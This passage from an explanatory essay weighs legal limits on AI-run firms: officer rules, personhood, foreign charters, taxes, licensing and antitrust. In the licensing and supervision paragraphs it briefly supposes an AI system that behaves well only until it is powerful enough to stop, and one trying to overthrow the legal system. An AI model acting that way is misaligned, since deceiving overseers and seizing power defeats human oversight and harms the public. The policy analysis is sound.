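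The officer rule helps against gradual disempowerment because it keeps a person in a position to object when a firm's decisions harm people. It does less about concentrated wealth, since the owner whose wealth is growing fastest could appoint herself as the officer and carry on as before. A careful officer would also slow the firm down. This would give an advantage to competitors in countries without the rule, and owners would press their officers to approve whatever the system proposed.

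### What an AI-run firm needs from a charter

Early legislatures could attach conditions to charters because founders badly wanted what incorporation offered. Whether modern governments could do the same depends on what an AI-run firm needs from them.

In a firm without human owners, the AI system could not hold a bank account or sign a lease without a company or some other legal person to act through, so the state could set strict terms for creating one. The law professor Carla Reyes suggests that fully autonomous entities might get only the capacity to be sued and to buy insurance, which would protect the people who deal with them. An entity with such limited rights could hardly run a business, so her suggestion would be almost a ban on such firms.

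Some campaigners would prefer to refuse AI systems personhood altogether. In *Should AIs be people too?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, Brakel (2026) argues that firms could give dangerous decisions to a separate AI entity and let it fail when things went wrong. He adds that nobody knows whether fines or the threat of being switched off would affect an AI system as penalties affect a person. He cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool controlled by humans. The quoted question did not mention limits on human-owned firms, so the result is weak evidence of support for them.

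An ownerless AI system might keep running even if the law refuses it personhood. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that pays its own server bills and continues to operate after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when its owners are abroad or impossible to find. On this view, giving the system a legal identity and some property would give courts assets to seize.

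A rich human owner with an AI workforce would need much less from the state. Unlike the ten bridge investors, she has no partners who might withdraw their money. She can own the chips and buildings herself and leave them to her children through a trust. Trammell expects outside investors to matter less if wealth becomes very concentrated, because few companies would bother selling shares to people who own almost nothing. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

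The owner would probably still want limited liability, since an accident caused by one firm could otherwise cost her everything. Lawmakers could offer it only to companies that stay under the cap. But the richer she became, the more easily she could buy insurance instead, and if she were very rich she might accept the risk. The state has the most bargaining power when a firm is small and needs investors, but nobody is worried about the firm at that stage. So the state would have to impose any conditions from the beginning and reserve the power to tighten them later.

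Governments could also make registration more valuable by making it harder to do business without it. Arbel and colleagues suggest holding businesses jointly liable if they deal with an AI agent without checking its credentials, and shutting unregistered agents out of the financial system. A rich owner would then need an A-corp even if she wanted neither investors nor limited liability. The charter would effectively be a licence to use AI in business, and a government could attach a size limit to it. Arbel and colleagues do not propose a general cap, so this combination is an inference.

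### Foreign charters

Any limit would give firms a reason to incorporate somewhere else, as New Jersey's experience showed. Full automation could also make it easier to move the business itself. Factories currently need workers, often skilled ones, but Trammell notes that robot factories could operate in places with hardly any people, and perhaps eventually in international waters or space.

Fast growth also lets owners shift investment between countries faster. Suppose an owner has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them introduces a cap or a tax. She leaves her existing equipment where it is but invests all new profits in the other country. Trammell calculates that at a 5% return, the second country would have twice as much of her capital as the first after about a decade. At the 50% return in the example, this would take one year.

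A country could apply its limits to every company that does business there, wherever it was chartered. This would work well against firms that wanted to sell to the country's people or use its power grid, but less well if AI-run firms mostly traded with each other. A single country would also have trouble applying a cap on common control, because it would need reliable ownership records from everywhere the owner had companies.

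Arbel and colleagues propose that countries recognise one another's A-corps if they meet minimum standards, much as American states have recognised one another's corporations since *Bank of Augusta v. Earle*. The standards could include a cap. But a country that refused to join might attract so much investment that it outgrew the others. Trammell warns that it could then threaten anyone who tried to sanction it, so an agreement would be easier to enforce before any country had pulled far ahead.

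### Lost output and political favours

Some useful projects, such as an advanced chip factory or a nuclear power station, need far more than $100 million, so a single company under that cap could not build them. Lawmakers would probably make exceptions, as Pennsylvania did for iron and steel. They would probably start with chips and energy, which are also among the industries where concentrated control would matter most.

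A cap that discouraged investment could make everyone poorer. If the owner in the example spent a $50 million payout instead of reinvesting it at 50% a year, the economy would lose capital that could have grown to nearly $2.9 billion in ten years. Trammell argues that taxes on capital would slow growth more in an automated economy than they do now, because growth would depend directly on how much people save. The same reasoning applies to a cap if owners respond by saving less, which would leave governments with less wealth to share out.

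Splitting large firms could also make AI harder to supervise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that spreading powerful systems widely is not automatically safe, because someone still has to monitor them. One large company may be easier to inspect than 333 small ones. But Arbel and colleagues see an advantage in having many firms, because firms that profit from trade and a stable legal system would have a reason to resist any single AI system that tried to overthrow that legal system.

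Exceptions and renewals would let officials hand out favours. New York's bank promoters offered legislators shares in the 1810s, when far less money was involved. An owner with $33 billion could spend 1% of it, about $330 million, on winning an exemption. Large firms might support a cap if they expected exemptions that their rivals would not get. A government could also misuse its power to refuse renewal, for instance by threatening the owner of a newspaper that criticised it. Fixed rules that apply to every firm would reduce both dangers, but they would leave less room for projects that deserve an exception.

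### Other legal tools

Several existing tools could serve some of the same purposes as charter limits. They differ most in how they would affect an owner who grows without ever breaking the law.

| Tool | When it takes effect | Effect on the owner who would otherwise reach $33 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on common control | At $100 million | Limits what she controls, though not her other investments |
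| Liability and compulsory insurance | After harm, or when she buys insurance | Small if her firms are safe |
| Licence that lets safe firms grow | Before each expansion | Slows her down |
| Tax of 40% on profits | Every year | Leaves her with $1.9 billion |
| Antitrust law | When firms merge, collude or abuse market power | Small if her firms are spread across many markets |

Liability is the best of these at compensating victims. Leibo and colleagues would adapt the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could set aside for an enslaved person to trade with, and that capped the owner's liability at its value. An AI agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could operate. If the required sum were large enough, this would address Brakel's fear of a company that fails and leaves nothing behind. It would not limit power gained without causing legally recognised harm.

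Licensing can work as a more flexible cap. Arbel and colleagues mention tying a company's permitted size to its record of trustworthy behaviour. If the limit started at $100 million and doubled after every three years without a serious breach, the owner could control $6.4 billion after twenty years. But a record of good behaviour is weak protection against an AI system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop. Arbel and colleagues reply to this concern that a system with a lawful way to gain resources would have less to gain from turning against people. A hard cap would protect against such a system more reliably, because it would not require judging the system's intentions.

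A tax on profits would probably be the simplest way to slow the fastest-growing owners. A 40% tax would cut annual growth from 50% to 30% and raise about $1.3 billion over twenty years from this one owner. Arbel and colleagues favour taxing A-corps and redistributing the money. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many trees to cut from a growing forest. They find that the right rate depends on how much people value the present over the future. A patient society might let the systems grow first and tax them later, but it would then have to collect from much more powerful owners.

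Trammell also considers requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. This would slow the growth of wealth among those who save the most, and it might win political support more easily than a tax. Like a tax, it would leave owners in control of any business they could still afford to keep.

Antitrust law targets abuses of market power more than size. The owner could have 333 firms, each in a different market and too small there to interest a regulator. If a firm did have a monopoly, the authorities would have to prove how the firm had gained or used it. The American Ice Company held out in New York for eleven years, and in that time a firm growing 50% a year would become about 86 times as large.
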